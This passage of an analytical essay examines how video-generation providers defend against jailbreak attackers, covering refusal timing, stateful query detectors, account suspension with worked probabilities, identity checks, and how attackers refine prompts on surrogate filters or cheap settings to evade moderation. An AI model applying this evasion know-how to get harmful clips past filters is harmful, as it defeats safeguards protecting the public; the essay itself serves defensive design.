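An attacker who gets a vague refusal message still learns that the attempt failed, and Peng and colleagues assume that attackers have only this accept-or-refuse signal for refining prompts. The delay can reveal more, because an immediate refusal points to the prompt filter, while one that arrives after a minute or two suggests that the service rendered a clip. To hide this difference, a provider would have to delay every refusal, so honest customers would wait just as long to learn that they needed to change a word.

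Vague refusals already frustrate people. In *Omni Flash video generation is currently not usable*, a customer complained on Google's forum about paying for a blocked video of a porcelain statue in a science fiction museum and getting no useful explanation. If a provider charges for refusals and doesn't explain them, honest customers have to pay for each guess at what went wrong.

Silently rewriting a prompt gives an attacker less information than a vague refusal does. An attacker who receives a harmless clip can't easily tell whether the service changed the prompt or the generator failed to follow it. Honest customers can't tell either, unless the service shows them the rewritten prompt, which would also help the attacker.

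### Looking for related queries

An attacker who keeps revising one request sends a series of similar prompts. The idea of detecting such a series comes from research on image classifiers. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed storing each customer's images and comparing new ones with them. The system would cancel the account when it detected an attack in progress. They measured the attacker's cost by the number of detections before success, because each detection would force the attacker to open a new account.

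*Blacklight* (2020), which describes a later detector, found that this method caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, leaving it open to a persistent attacker with several accounts. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the Blacklight detector cut the success of leading attacks, in some cases to zero. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that attackers who adapt to such detectors have since weakened them.

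These detectors can also mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which look alike even when no one is attacking. Customers of video services would cause the same problem, because they often reword a prompt several times to fix a face or a camera movement.

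A better warning sign is a series of similar prompts that the filters keep blocking. Vidu's *Content Moderation*, a policy page for a video API, has a similar rule under which repeated violations, including "repeated attempts to resubmit a flagged input", may lead to suspension. The rule doesn't affect customers who revise accepted prompts, but it could still penalize someone for revising a prompt that was wrongly blocked.

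Even a perfect detector can only analyze the queries that reach the service. SceneSplit may send 15 related prompts for one request, and BSB may have the service render nine clips. DIVA sends only one image-text pair per request, so there is no series to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner similarly distinguished attacks that query the target from attacks prepared entirely offline.

### Closing the account

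Several providers say they act against accounts as well as individual prompts. OpenAI said that for Sora 2 it combined automation with human review "to detect patterns of misuse", imposed penalties, and gave users notice and a chance to respond. Its help page *Why did I receive a warning about my account?* lists attempts to get around safety filters as one reason for a warning. For images, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* card from September 2026 says the company has expanded its monitoring and enforcement.

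Runway tells API customers in its *Content Moderation System* that it will suspend their accounts if moderation blocks too many of their requests. Vidu warns that it may do the same.

The following example shows how much protection a suspension rule can give. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1 probability of succeeding, a 0.5 probability of being flagged, and a 0.4 probability of neither, as when the service delivers a harmless clip. The third flag closes the account.

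Attempts that do neither don't affect which comes first, so only the others matter. Of those, one in six succeeds and five in six get a flag. The account closes before any success only if the first three all get flags:

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.1+0.5}\right)^3 = \left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^3 \approx 0.58$$

The attacker therefore succeeds before drawing three flags 42% of the time. If testing prompts on a surrogate raises the chance of success to 0.3 per attempt and lowers the chance of a flag to 0.1, only a quarter of the attempts that end in a success or a flag are flagged. The chance of three flags before a success is then under 2%, and the attacker succeeds first 98% of the time.

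| | Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a flag per attempt | Succeeds before the account closes | Average harmful clips per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 42% | 0.6 |
| Poor surrogate | 0.12 | 0.45 | 51% | 0.8 |
| Good surrogate | 0.3 | 0.1 | 98% | 9 |

The last column shows the number of harmful clips per account for an attacker who continues until the account is closed. A good surrogate raises this number from less than one to nine, because better prompts succeed more often and attract fewer flags. Surrogates therefore make both pricing and account suspension less effective.

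A stricter rule that closed the account at the first flag would not solve the problem. An attacker with a good surrogate would still succeed before being flagged 75% of the time, compared with 17% without a surrogate.

Honest customers would also lose their accounts. In OpenAI's tests on violence and gore, the Sora 2 output checks blocked 3% of harmless clips. At that rate, 58% of customers would get three flags and lose their accounts within 100 clips, or five months at 20 clips a month. Clearing the flags every month would reduce that share to about 10% over the same period, but an attacker could then stop after two flags and wait for the next month.

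Runway customers whose accounts are suspended can appeal by email, according to the company's *Account suspensions*, a page mainly about automated use of its website. If Runway rejects the appeal, it cancels the plan without a refund and the customer loses access to their work. Customers with a good reason for a request can still be flagged, since *Why is my input getting content moderated?* says Runway can't exempt particular accounts or subjects, whatever the intent.

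### Checking who opens an account

Suspension achieves little if the attacker can open another account in a minute. Without a surrogate, the attacker in the example succeeds 67% of the time with two accounts and 94% with five. Identity checks would make replacement accounts harder to get and might discourage people who fear being traced.

Suppose getting past an identity check costs an attacker $50 per account. Without a surrogate, accounts would add an average of $83 to the cost of each harmful clip. With a good surrogate, they would add less than $6, because each account lasts nine clips. The checks would still help the police or the provider identify someone afterwards if the attacker had used a real identity.

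Every honest customer would have to go through the same identity check, which would take time, exclude some people without suitable documents, and give the provider personal data that thieves might steal. Customers with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as people making satire about a repressive government, might leave. A provider could reduce these burdens by asking for identification only after several flags, but an attacker with a good surrogate might never be flagged that often.

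### Making surrogates less useful

In the example, the poor surrogate barely helps the attacker, so a provider that wants suspension and price to deter attacks also has to make its service hard to predict from outside.

Providers will find it harder to increase the number of queries an attack needs if their defences are public. Liang and colleagues have released the code for T2VShield, and anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, the language model that TrajShield uses by default. An attacker could run either defence locally and keep only the prompts that get past it. Providers could use private models, thresholds and examples instead, but outside researchers would then find it harder to check the defences for mistakes.

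Honest developers also need to predict which prompts the filters will block. Runway advises API customers to screen prompts before sending them, to avoid suspension. This is sensible advice for an app with careless users, but attackers do the same thing when they test prompts on a moderation model.

A provider's own cheap settings, such as low resolution, may be another good surrogate. Liang and colleagues found almost the same attack success rate at the lowest and highest resolutions they tested (52.4% and 53.1%), although the smaller videos took much less time to generate. They warn that attackers could refine prompts at low resolution. Providers can make this riskier by counting flags against an account across all their models and settings. This would affect honest customers too, since many probably make rough drafts on the cheap settings.

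Frequent changes to the filters would also make old test results less useful, and random variation in how strictly a service treats borderline prompts would make a local copy less accurate. Customers would dislike both. The customer who complained about the porcelain statue wrote that artists need "predictable systems", and someone halfway through a film has a serious problem if a prompt that worked yesterday fails today. Random variation would do the least damage if the provider used it only to block borderline prompts it would otherwise accept, and didn't count those blocks as flags.
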